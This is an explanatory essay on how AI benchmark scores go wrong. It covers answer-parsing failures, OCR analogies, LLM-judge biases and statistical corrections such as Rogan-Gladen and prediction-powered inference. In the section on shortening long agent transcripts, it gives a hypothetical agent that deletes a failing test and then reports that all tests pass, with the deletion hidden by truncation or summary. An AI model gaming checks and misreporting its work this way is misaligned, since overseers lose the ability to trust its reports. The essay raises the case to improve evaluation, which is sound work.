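Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured parsing failures for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and a parser looked for that phrase. A language model also compared each response with the answer key, and the researchers used its verdicts as reference labels. Human reviewers agreed with 97.5% of the 3,212 labels they checked.

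The table shows results for four models on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The last two columns show how far, in percentage points, the parser-based score was from the score based on the reference labels, one for responses in which the parser found nothing and the other for responses in which it found something.

| Model | Parser found no answer | Effect of these failures | Effect of errors in the other responses |
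|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 36.4% | −3.8 | +5.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.6% | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 51.1% | −22.3 | −3.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.8% | −1.3 | −37.3 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Larger models often follow the format better. Within the Llama-3 family, the failure rate fell from 36.4% for the smallest model to 7.4% for the largest. But OLMo-3 32B failed more often than the smallest Llama, so size isn't the only factor. The failure rate also depends on the questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the parser found an answer in almost every OLMo-3 32B response.

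The 2,048-token limit may explain part of the difference, because models tend to write more on hard questions and may reach the limit before finishing. The published failure rates don't separate these truncated responses from complete ones in the wrong format.

A parsing failure lowers a model's score only if the response was right. The parser failed on 36.4% of the small Llama's responses, but this lowered its score by only 3.8 points, because only about one in ten of the unparsed responses had the right answer. For OLMo-3 32B, more than four in ten of them did. A strict parser can therefore lower a good model's score more than a bad one's, even at the same failure rate.

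Conversion errors lowered Qwen-3 32B's scores far more than its failure rate suggests. The parser nearly always found the phrase "Final answer:", but the extracted text often didn't match the key, probably because the parser takes everything after the phrase on the same line and the scorer requires an exact match. If the model writes the correct letter and then repeats the text of that option, it gets a zero. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, these errors lowered Qwen-3 32B's rank among the 36 models by an average of almost 18 places.

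Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that parser-based scores agreed with the reference labels 88.8% of the time across the multiple-choice benchmarks. Agreement rose to 90.5% when a small judge model they had trained scored only the responses that the parser couldn't read, and to 97.7% when it scored every response. Most of the errors the judge removed were therefore in responses that the parser seemed to have handled, and a spot-check limited to parsing failures would have missed them.

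*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a language model for European languages, describes a smaller comparison that used human scoring as the reference. It covered three models' responses to 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. A parser scored the responses using regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text, and a person compared each response with the answer key. The table lists the parser's score first and the person's second.

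| Benchmark | Gemma-3 27B | Qwen-3 32B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80 / 80 | 79 / 85 | 84 / 89 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 59 / 59 | 59 / 73 | 56 / 66 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82 / 93 | 59 / 90 | 57 / 92 |

On MMLU, the parser scored Gemma one question ahead of Qwen, but the person scored it five behind. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma went from three questions ahead of Llama in the parser's scores to seven behind in the person's. On GSM8K, Gemma's lead over Qwen shrank from 23 questions in the parser's scores to three in the person's.

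A hundred questions are too few to settle which model is better on the full benchmarks, but the scoring errors on these questions were large, including at least 35 for Llama on GSM8K. The parser made no mistakes on Gemma's MMLU responses because Gemma followed the expected format. An evaluator who spot-checked only those responses would have missed the parser's errors, so a sample needs to include responses from every model in the comparison.

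### A sample of extractions checked by hand

The closest counterpart to proofreading a sample of OCR text is the hand check in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, which found a 98.7% extraction success rate across 500 responses from different tasks and model families.

If that figure is right, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is about 0.6% to 2.7%. This would be good evidence that the parser worked well on these 14 arithmetic tasks, where models were told to put their answers in a marked box. It wouldn't be much evidence of how well the parser works on other tasks or formats, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the human checkers might have missed.

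There are also reasons to doubt the figure. No whole number of responses is 98.7% of 500, since 493 would be 98.6% and 494 would be 98.8%. The paper gives the same success rate for more than 5,000 responses and again for 2.1 million, far too many to check by hand. It divides the failures into three causes that account for 47%, 31% and 22%, but the six or seven failures in a sample of 500 can't produce those percentages.

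The figures for the parser's stages don't add up to the total either. The parser first looks for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is". After that it searches blocks of code, and finally the last lines of the response.

| Stage | Share of responses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed answer | 68.4% | 94.2% |
| Answer phrase | 22.3% | 88.7% |
| Code block | 5.1% | 85.3% |
| Last lines | 4.2% | 72.1% |

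Weighting each success rate by its share of responses gives an overall rate of about 91.6%. Later stages may have succeeded on some responses where earlier ones failed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A more serious problem is that the parser, as the paper describes it, sometimes uses the correct answer to decide whether an extraction is valid. For division, it accepts only a number close to the true result, and for sorting, only a correctly sorted list. If a model gives a wrong quotient, the parser rejects it and searches the rest of the response. If it finds nothing acceptable, the response counts as unparseable and is excluded from the accuracy figures, so the score could leave out real mistakes by the model. The equivalent in digitization would be to drop a page from the sample because the OCR text didn't match the original.

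The researchers who collected responses from chat websites also checked extractions by hand and, by coincidence, reported the same rate, 98.7%. One of them reviewed 1,280 items and disagreed with the extraction on 17. Ten of those 17 were among the 253 items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a disagreement rate of about 4%.

The reviewer looked only at responses from the lowest-scoring runs that the software had scored as wrong or couldn't extract, except for 100 items drawn at random from one benchmark. This selection is an efficient way to find right answers that received a zero, but it misses responses where the parser extracted the wrong letter and that letter happened to match the key. The 98.7% therefore describes the responses that looked wrong, not all responses, and is little help in estimating how many points models received but didn't earn. The reviewer could also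 see the extracted answer and the key while deciding, which may have encouraged agreement.

### Shortening the record of a long task

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and the transcript of its messages, commands and results can be too long for a judge model to read at once. The evaluation software can then cut the transcript or have another model summarise it, but either method can remove information needed for scoring.

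Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and one of the program's tests keeps failing. The agent deletes the test and reports that all tests pass. If the software keeps only the end of the transcript, the judge sees the report but not the deletion. A summary that reads "the agent fixed the program and all remaining tests pass" also omits the deletion. In either case, the judge may grade the record sensibly and still give the wrong score, because the error occurred in the conversion.

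The error rates for extracted answers don't apply to summaries. An extracted answer either matches the one the model gave or doesn't, but a summary can leave out the step that decides the score even when every sentence in it is true. A checker has to compare the summary with the full transcript, which takes much longer than finding a final answer. The evaluator can reduce the work by recording which transcripts the software shortened and sampling those separately.

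## How do conversion errors differ from the errors of judges and tested models?

A zero in an evaluation log may come from a wrong answer, an answer the parser misread, a mistaken judge or a faulty answer key. The evaluator needs to know which, because a wrong answer should keep its zero, whereas a parser error is a reason to fix the parser and rescore the stored responses. Four tests help tell these errors apart.

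| Test | Source error | Conversion error | Judging error | Tested-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a source settle the matter? | Only something outside the record, such as a fresh solution to the problem | Yes, the page or the full response | Only if the question has a definite answer | Only if the question has a definite answer |
| Does the error repeat under the same conditions? | Yes, for every model | Always with a fixed rule, usually with a language model | Often | Not always |
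| Does it depend on content or form? | Content | Mostly form | Both | Mostly content |
| Does a different converter remove it from the stored output? | No | Often | No, though a different judge may | No |

Of the three kinds of error, conversion errors are the easiest to settle and the most consistent. A fixed parser makes the same mistake every time it reads the same response, whereas Zhang and Martinez found that a judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same response. The tested model may also answer a repeated question differently, so an investigation has to start from the stored response.

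Rejecting "(B)" because the parser expects "B" is an error of form, unless the question was testing whether the model could follow the format.

Rescoring stored output can show how much of a score comes from the converter. MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, uses a language model to extract each answer before it applies a closest-spelling rule. Hasan and Lwowski found that the rule added 10 points to the score when they skipped the extraction and applied it directly to the raw responses, but only 0.9 points with the extraction step. A tested model's wrong answer stays wrong when the converter changes, unless the new converter mistakenly turns it into the correct one.

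### Why conversion errors are not random noise

OCR software confuses particular letters, and those letters are more common in texts from some periods than from others, so conversion errors are not equally likely in every record. If they were, they would add noise to a comparison without favouring either side, and a larger sample would reduce that noise.

The long s is the best-known example. English printers used it until about 1800, and early versions of Google's OCR often read it as an f. These misreadings then appeared as historical trends in Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in scanned books from each year. *More on "culturomics"* (Liberman, December 2010) passes on an example from the blogger Giles Thomas. The chart showed a swearword beginning with f as hugely popular from 1750 to 1820 and then rarely used for 140 years. Thomas looked at uses from 1750 to 1755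 and found that the intended word was always "suck". Someone who saw only the chart could easily have explained the decline by Victorian prudishness.

The confusion also made real words seem rare. *Finding the long s* (2011), a mailing-list message, quotes Brian Ogilvie, who was stunned at how rarely "papist" appeared before 1800 and then realized that he needed to search for "papift".

A false trend appears when the error rate changes over time. Suppose authors used "sunk" 100 times per million words in every decade. If the software misread a tenth of these uses throughout, the chart would show a flat line at 90. If it misread nine tenths before 1800 and none afterwards, the chart would show a false rise from 10 to 100. It would also show 90 extra uses of "funk" per million words before 1800.

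Not every regular misreading does this much damage. OCR software often misreads "him" as "hirn", but Underwood (2010), in *several varieties of noise and the theme to love story*, found that "hirn" was about a thousandth as common as "him". Even twenty equally common misreadings would remove only about 2% of the uses of "him". The swearword was much more vulnerable because it was so rare in print that a modest number of misread s's could far outnumber its real uses.

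Researchers can limit the damage by leaving out the affected period. *Neutral evolution and turnover over centuries of English word popularity* (2017) treats the data from before 1800 with caution for this reason. Google has since improved its OCR, but a fix can also create the opposite error. Once the text-copying tool in Google Books could recognize the long s, one reader of Liberman's post noticed that it sometimes turned a real f into an s.

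Newer OCR systems make their own characteristic errors. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested twelve language models on 1,029 pages of 18th-century Russian books. In 59% of files, GPT-4o inserted letters that earlier reforms had already removed from the typeface, although one would expect such models to modernize old spelling. The insertions followed patterns, such as placing one obsolete letter in reflexive verb endings. A historian who relied on the output could conclude that the old letters survived decades longer than they did.

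In an AI evaluation, the tested models take the place of the historical periods. The ScienceQA parser that rejected answers in parentheses failed on 84% of one model's responses but only 7% of another's. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 75%. If a parser loses a tenth of the correct answers from both, their scores are 72% and 67.5%, and A still leads. If it loses a tenth of A's correct answers and none of B's, B leads 75% to 72%. Adding more questions would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

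The problem also arises without a parser. Some evaluators ignore the written response and take the option letter to which the tested model assigns the highest probability. On OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about medical images, Hasan and Lwowski found that Llama-3.2-11B favoured the letter A on 459 of 600 questions, although A was the right answer to 29% of them.

### Errors that look like good text

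Some conversion errors can be spotted without checking the source. When a typist for the Deutsches Textarchiv wrote "päbstlicben" for "päbstlichen" (papal), the error introduced "cb", an uncommon letter sequence in German. Haaf and colleagues compiled a list of such sequences so that a program could search the whole corpus for them.

Plausible errors escape this kind of search. Haaf and colleagues give several examples in which the mistake produced another German word:

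| Printed word | Typed word |
|---|---|
| Annalen (annals) | Annaten (annates, a church tax) |
| Aufſatz (essay) | Auſſatz (leprosy) |
| Laufe (course) | Laute (lute) |
| Haide (heath) | Halde (dump) |

Someone who searches the corpus for leprosy will find the essay, but someone who searches for essays will miss it, and neither will see any sign of a problem.

Typists and older OCR programs produce wrong but real words by accident, when a misread letter happens to make another word. Many newer systems use a language model that reads the page image and writes out the text. The model uses patterns in which words usually follow one another, so its mistakes tend to be fluent. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found that when language models substituted one word for another in Ancient Greek and Arabic books, the result was more often a real word than with traditional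 OCR.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with traditional OCR systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, while the best traditional system had 5.74%. But some language models added names to lists of people, or replaced the name of a person or country with another. In most of these substitutions, the original word was clearly legible.

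Such mistakes barely change the character error rate. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing one five-letter surname with another adds at most 0.25 percentage points, even though that name could be the most important word on the page for someone investigating a disappearance.

Gardella and colleagues don't report how often the models invented text, but *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) gives a count for a different collection, German patent registers from 1877 to 1918. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed 41 randomly chosen pages with 1,385 entries, and the study found five notable errors, each on a different page. The model had invented words in two cases, left text out in two others, and changed "Versteinung" (turning to stone) to "Verkoksung" (coking) in the fifth.

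That is one entry in 277, but one page in eight. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of pages runs from about 5% to 26%. The share may be higher in the full collection than in this sample, because the researchers also used these 41 pages to refine their instructions to the model. Still, the model's text was more accurate than the research assistants' first attempt for 27 of the 41 pages and less accurate for 13, and the assistants had skipped some entries.

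The structure of a collection can expose some plausible errors without a page-by-page check. The model once read patent number 609 as 600, and a program flagged the duplicate because no two patents should have the same number. An evaluator can make similar checks, for example by looking for an extracted option E on a question with four options, but no such check will catch a B extracted as a C.

Newer models still have this problem. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey from November, lists invented and missing text among their current limitations.

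### Correcting what should stay wrong

The Deutsches Textarchiv's rule treats copying a misprint as correct, so the typist who silently corrected "drs" to "des" made an error. A misprint can also cause a transcription error in the letter beside it. German blackletter has one capital for both I and J, and the archive told typists to write I before a consonant and J before a vowel. In one book, the printer had set "u" instead of "n" after this capital, so the typist followed the rule and wrote J instead of I. Haaf and colleagues counted this as a transcription error and later changed the rule, so that typists no longer had to interpret the letter.

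Language models make silent corrections too. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured this by altering about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents and rendering the documents as clear page images. They scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and replaced some letters with similar-looking or random ones. A faithful transcription would reproduce the altered words.

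When olmOCR misread a scrambled English word, it produced the original, unscrambled word 59% of the time. For Tesseract, a traditional program, the figure was zero. The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but its table breaks down only the misread ones. olmOCR misread 4.8% of the scrambled words, so it restored about 2.8% of all the scrambled words. Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so this error isn't inevitable in a language model.

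In a separate test, the researchers highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the words with similar-looking letters, but none of the words with random letters, which gave it no clue to the original. It never restored a scrambled word of eight letters or more.

Scrambling words also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words on the page, from 0.40% to 2.93%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a converter's mistakes stay close to the faulty text that caused them.

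Karamolegkou and colleagues also altered characters, in Greek and Arabic, and found a larger difference. At the strongest setting, the median increase in the Greek character error rate was 3 to 6 percentage points for the traditional systems and 13 to 42 for the language models. They note that some of the language models' increase may come from difficulty reading unfamiliar letter sequences rather than from silent correction.

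Lee, Ak and colleagues hadn't told the models what to do with misspellings. Gardella and colleagues had told them to preserve the spelling and invent nothing, but some models still corrected it, and not consistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelled "avejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" (permanent) as the typist had written it.

The counterpart in an AI evaluation is an extractor that repairs a wrong answer. Suppose the tested model gets the question about the boxes of pens again, calculates that 6 × 7 = 42, but then writes "ANSWER: 48". A language model used as an extractor might correct this to 42, and the tested model would get a point for an answer it didn't give. The closest-spelling rule did something similar when it turned "The object is a nail" into a correct "Yes", although it only compares spellings.

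Silent repair is hard to notice because the extracted answer matches the key. Someone who reviews only responses scored zero will never see it. To find it, a checker has to read responses that received a point and write down the answer each one gives before looking at the extraction. An evaluator can also plant responses with an obvious slip in the final line and count how many the extractor repairs.

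### What sways a judge

A judge's errors also tend to go in particular directions. Judges may prefer the first of two answers, the longer one or the one with more elaborate formatting. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes length bias as a tendency to score longer outputs higher even when the extra text adds nothing of substance. These errors depend on the response's form, as parser errors do, but rereading the response will not remove them, because the judge received the right text.

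*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a test of six cognitive biases that found signs of bias in about 40% of a set of comparisons. It also cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway people as well as models. A spot-check can therefore confirm a judge's mistake if the human checker is swayed by the same formatting.

To measure a bias, evaluators can give the judge two answers of equal quality that differ in one respect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with pairs that should end in a tie. For length, it calculates:

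bias score = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter one

If a judge prefers the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, prefers the shorter one in 10 and calls the other 10 ties, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An unbiased judge would score about 0.

This only works if the pairs differ in nothing else that matters. In 34 of the study's 50 length pairs, the longer answer came first. A judge that always chose the first answer, whatever its length, would have a length bias of 34/50 − 16/50 = 0.36. In the formatting pairs, the formatted answer always came first, so the same judge would get the maximum formatting bias of 1 even though it ignored formatting. Showing every pair in both orders separates a preference for the first answer from a preference for length or formatting, because the preference for the first answer then cancels out.

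A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. When questions have definite answers, an evaluator can look at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the competing answer is right, since quality can't explain a preference for the wrong one.

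A judge may favour a tested model even when the two are different models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies whether judges favour models from their own family, such as those from the same developer, and cites evidence that they also favour models that merely function in similar ways to them.

### Mistakes that the judge and the tested model share

A judge without an answer key must work out for itself whether a response is right. If it shares the tested model's misconception, it will accept the wrong answer, even if length and style don't bias it.

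Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly. One judge makes the same mistake as the model on 10 of those 200 questions, and another does so on 120. If both judges accept every correct answer, the first gives the model 81% and the second 92%. Both judges might be equally good at answering the questions themselves, and their scores differ because they get different questions wrong.

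Asking the second judge again or adding a third judge with the same misconceptions won't reveal the problem. The judges' agreement would look like confirmation, just as two proofreaders who find the same easy errors look more thorough than they are. A judge's preference for related models doesn't measure shared mistakes either, since a judge can favor a model's style without making the same mistakes.

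In OCR, too, comparing models' outputs can catch some errors and miss others. Gardella and colleagues found that different language models invented different words for the same unreadable part of a page, so a comparison would reveal that something was wrong. But if two models both change "sdanartd" to "standard", they will agree on a word that isn't on the page.

Evaluators can test whether a judge and a tested model share mistakes by using questions with trustworthy answer keys. They collect the model's wrong answers, show them to the judge without the key, and count how many it accepts. Repeating this with several judges shows whether one accepts unusually many of a particular model's wrong answers.

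### Tracing a disputed score

The response about the pens, with 42 in its working and 48 on its answer line, shows how an evaluator can trace a disputed score. The tested model was supposed to put its answer on a last line beginning with "ANSWER:", and the answer key is 42. A language model extracted 42 from the response, so the software recorded a score of 1. Someone noticed that an older parser had given the same response a 0.

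1. Find the stored response and check that it is complete. This one ends with an answer line, so the software didn't cut it off.
2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the key, the extracted answer or the score to write down the answer that the response gives. Following the instructions, this person writes 48. Hasan and Lwowski also allowed their readers to record that a response gave no answer or contradicted itself.
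3. Compare that answer with the extracted one. The extractor returned 42, so there is a conversion error.
4. Check the key by solving the problem independently. Six times seven is 42, so there is no source error.
5. Decide whether the answer from step 2 is right. It isn't, so the tested model made a mistake and should get a 0.
6. If a judge graded the response, compare its written verdict with the decision in step 5 and with the recorded score. A wrong verdict on a correctly extracted answer is a judging error, while a right verdict that the software recorded wrongly is another conversion error. There was no judge in this case.
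7. Run a different converter on the stored response. The older parser takes 48 from the answer line and gives a 0, which confirms the diagnosis.

A conversion error made the recorded 1 wrong and hid an error by the tested model. Someone who stopped at step 3 would know that the extraction was faulty but not what the score should be.

With other records for the same question, the steps lead to different results:

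| Answer in the response | Extracted answer | Key | Recorded score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 6 | 42 | 0 | Conversion error |
| 42 | 42 | 41 | 0 | Source error |
| 42 | 42 | 42 | 0, after a judge rejected the answer | Judging error |
| 48 | 48 | 42 | 0 | Tested-model error, correctly scored |

Hasan and Lwowski estimate that finding out what the models actually answered takes about one person-day per benchmark. It takes longer when the scoring rules are vague. If the instructions hadn't said which line counted, the reader in step 2 would have had to record both 42 and 48, and the evaluator would have had to choose a rule and apply it to every model's responses.

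## Can a sampled error rate correct a benchmark score?

An error rate doesn't show how far off a benchmark score is, because correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct can cancel out. For example, two scorers could each misjudge 10% of 1,000 answers from a model with a true accuracy of 50%. A scorer that makes 50 errors in each direction still gives the model 50%, while one that accepts 100 wrong answers and makes no other errors gives it 60%.

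Digitization projects publish a single sampled error rate. This is enough for most of their purposes, because any misread letter makes a text worse and the letters aren't added up into a score. An evaluator correcting a benchmark score also has to know which errors raised it and which lowered it.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives when it checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. Because these errors partly cancelled out, they moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points, which implies about 200 checked items and an error rate of 12%. Subtracting 12 points from the result would have made it less accurate.

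### Working back from the judge's score

To correct a score, an evaluator needs two error rates. Sensitivity (q1) is the share of truly correct responses that the scorer marks correct, and specificity (q0) is the share of truly incorrect responses that it marks incorrect. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the share of responses marked correct (p) consists of right answers that the scorer accepts and wrong answers that it accepts by mistake:

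p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The balanced scorer has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so p = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The lenient scorer has sensitivity of 1 and specificity of 0.8, so p = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI models used as judges. The same calculation removes a human checker's misses and false alarms from an error count. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of responses, the corrected accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

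The same judge can make one model look better than it is and another look worse:

| True accuracy | Judge's score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | +18 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

The judge has more wrong answers to accept by mistake when a model is weak, and more right answers to reject when it is strong. The judge also shrinks every difference between models. The models at 30% and 90% are 60 points apart, but their scores are 36 points apart. The ratio of the second gap to the first, 0.6, is the denominator of the correction, q0 + q1 − 1. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

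*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge with high overall accuracy can still have a low J. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. But its J is 0, so the correction can't be calculated because it divides by J.

### How precise is the corrected score?

Evaluators estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of responses that both people and the judge have scored. Suppose this sample has m1 correct responses and m0 incorrect ones, and the judge alone scores another n responses. The variance of the corrected accuracy is then approximately:

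variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Running the judge on more responses reduces only the p(1 − p)/n term, and the other two terms shrink only if people label more responses. Dividing by J² then increases all three terms, by a factor of 2.8 when J is 0.6.

Lee and colleagues turn this variance into a 95% interval, with small-sample adjustments like those in the Agresti-Coull interval. If the judge that accepted 60% of responses scored 1,000 responses and the calibration sample had 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, their formula would give an interval from 39% to 60%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 57% to 63% and miss the true accuracy of 50%. Even an unlimited number of judged responses would only narrow the corrected interval from 21 points to 18.

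The number of calibration responses needed depends heavily on the score. In one example, Lee and colleagues suppose that the same judge accepts 30% of an unlimited number of responses. They say you would then need about 200 calibration responses, half correct and half incorrect, to get an interval shorter than 10 percentage points.

That number looks too low for general use. The judge in this example accepts 30% of responses, which is what a judge with a specificity of 0.7 would accept if every response were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore 0, and the lower half of the interval is cut off. Even with this shorter interval, the published formula gives a length of about 0.13 with 200 calibration responses, and getting the length below 0.1 takes about 360. When the judge accepts 60% of responses, it takes about 650.

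Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by choosing the mix of correct and incorrect responses. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of, say, 10 correct and 10 incorrect responses, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. For the model with a true accuracy of 90%, their rule would divide 200 labels into about 150 correct responses and 50 incorrect ones. This method requires responses whose correctness people already know or can predict.

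Perfect agreement in a calibration sample doesn't remove the uncertainty either. For *MemoReason* (2026), a test of how models reason about a text they have been given, a person labelled 200 examples and agreed with the judge on all of them. The paper reports a lower bound of 98.2% for both sensitivity and specificity. That bound would require 200 examples for each rate, but sensitivity is estimated only from the positive examples and specificity only from the negative ones. With 100 of each, the bound for both rates would be 96.4%.

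### When the correction gives impossible answers

A corrected score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. In the catalogue study, the specificity for one set of films was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations between customers and an AI agent, in which people confirmed 23. Because the judge flagged nothing, p = 0 and the numerator of the correction is q0 − 1, which can't be positive. The formula therefore gives a defect rate of zero or less, and no other correction can recover the defects from a judge that flags none.

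A larger calibration sample doesn't help if the judges' error rates on it differ from their error rates on the data being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured how accurate several judges were under different conditions and then applied the correction. Of 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%, and for 28 of those the whole confidence interval was above 100%. The error rates came from a full test set, while most of the corrected accuracies were for easier subsets on which the judges made fewer mistakes.

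An evaluator who gets an impossible value at least knows that something is wrong. But the same mismatch could turn a judge's score of 60% into a corrected score of 45% when the true score is 55%, and the 45% would not look suspicious.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. People score a random sample of the responses, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the human and machine scores to the machine's average:

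estimate = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score) in the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of all responses. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 120 and people accept 100. The average difference is −20/200, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

A spot-check provides all the data for this calculation if the checkers record the direction of each error. The balanced scorer's errors would average 0, and the lenient scorer's would average −10 points.

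A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, that depends on how informative its verdicts are:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other responses − judge's average in the sample)

With λ = 1, PPI++ is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with the Rogan-Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, as long as the calibration sample is a random part of the evaluation. PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI.

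Their formulas give these 95% margins for the running example, with a true accuracy of 50%, 200 responses labelled by people and another 1,000 scored only by the judge:

| Method | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.3 |
| PPI | ±6.8 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5.7 |

Using the 200 human labels only to calibrate the judge would give a less precise estimate than averaging them and ignoring the judge's scores. Ordinary PPI barely improves on that average because it gives full weight to a judge that makes many mistakes.

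Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They treated a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 for each pair of models, as known and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. On a 100-point scale, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

Even the PPI++ intervals did not improve on those from the human votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes and no judge, the textbook formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for them to add much.

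PPI works better with better judges. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports results on the R-Judge test, where the judge's average was off by about 13 points. Three methods of this kind corrected the bias and produced 90% intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone, a gain equivalent to having about 40% to 55% more labels.

### Which assumption is safer?

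*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) separates methods that model the judge's error rates, such as Rogan-Gladen, from those that use its verdicts only as a helpful signal, such as PPI. The two kinds fail in different circumstances.

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration sample and the evaluation, but the share of correct responses can differ. PPI assumes that the average difference between human and machine scores is the same in both, and this difference changes with the share of correct responses.

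For example, an evaluator might reuse an old calibration sample in which 75% of the responses were correct. The judge in the running example scores such a sample at exactly 75%, so the average difference is 0 and PPI would leave the new model's score at 60%. Rogan-Gladen would correct it to 50%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct responses in the calibration sample from 25% to 75% and found that only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased among the five methods they compared.

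Those simulations held the judge's error rates constant. If the judge is stricter with the new model's style of answer, the old sensitivity is wrong and so is the Rogan-Gladen result. PPI with a fresh random sample of the new model's responses would still be right on average, because its correction doesn't depend on why the judge and the people disagree. Rogan-Gladen would also work with fresh labels, but less precisely.

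An evaluator who can label a random sample from the evaluation itself should therefore prefer PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is mainly useful when the only labels come from other data, and its correction then depends on whether the judge's error rates on that data also hold on the evaluation.

Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, and their simple formulas assume independent records and a fixed sampling plan. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. An evaluator who keeps collecting votes on whichever models look closest needs one of the newer versions designed for adaptive sampling.

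### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Because labelling is expensive, evaluators may want to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for every model. Fiedler (2026) tested this approach in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. A judge then read the reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

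In biology, the judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's responses than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen, and a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had 0.181 and 0.528. Most of the gap came from sensitivity, since Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's.

Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Fiedler estimated this difference in several ways, using a third of the questions for calibration:

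| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
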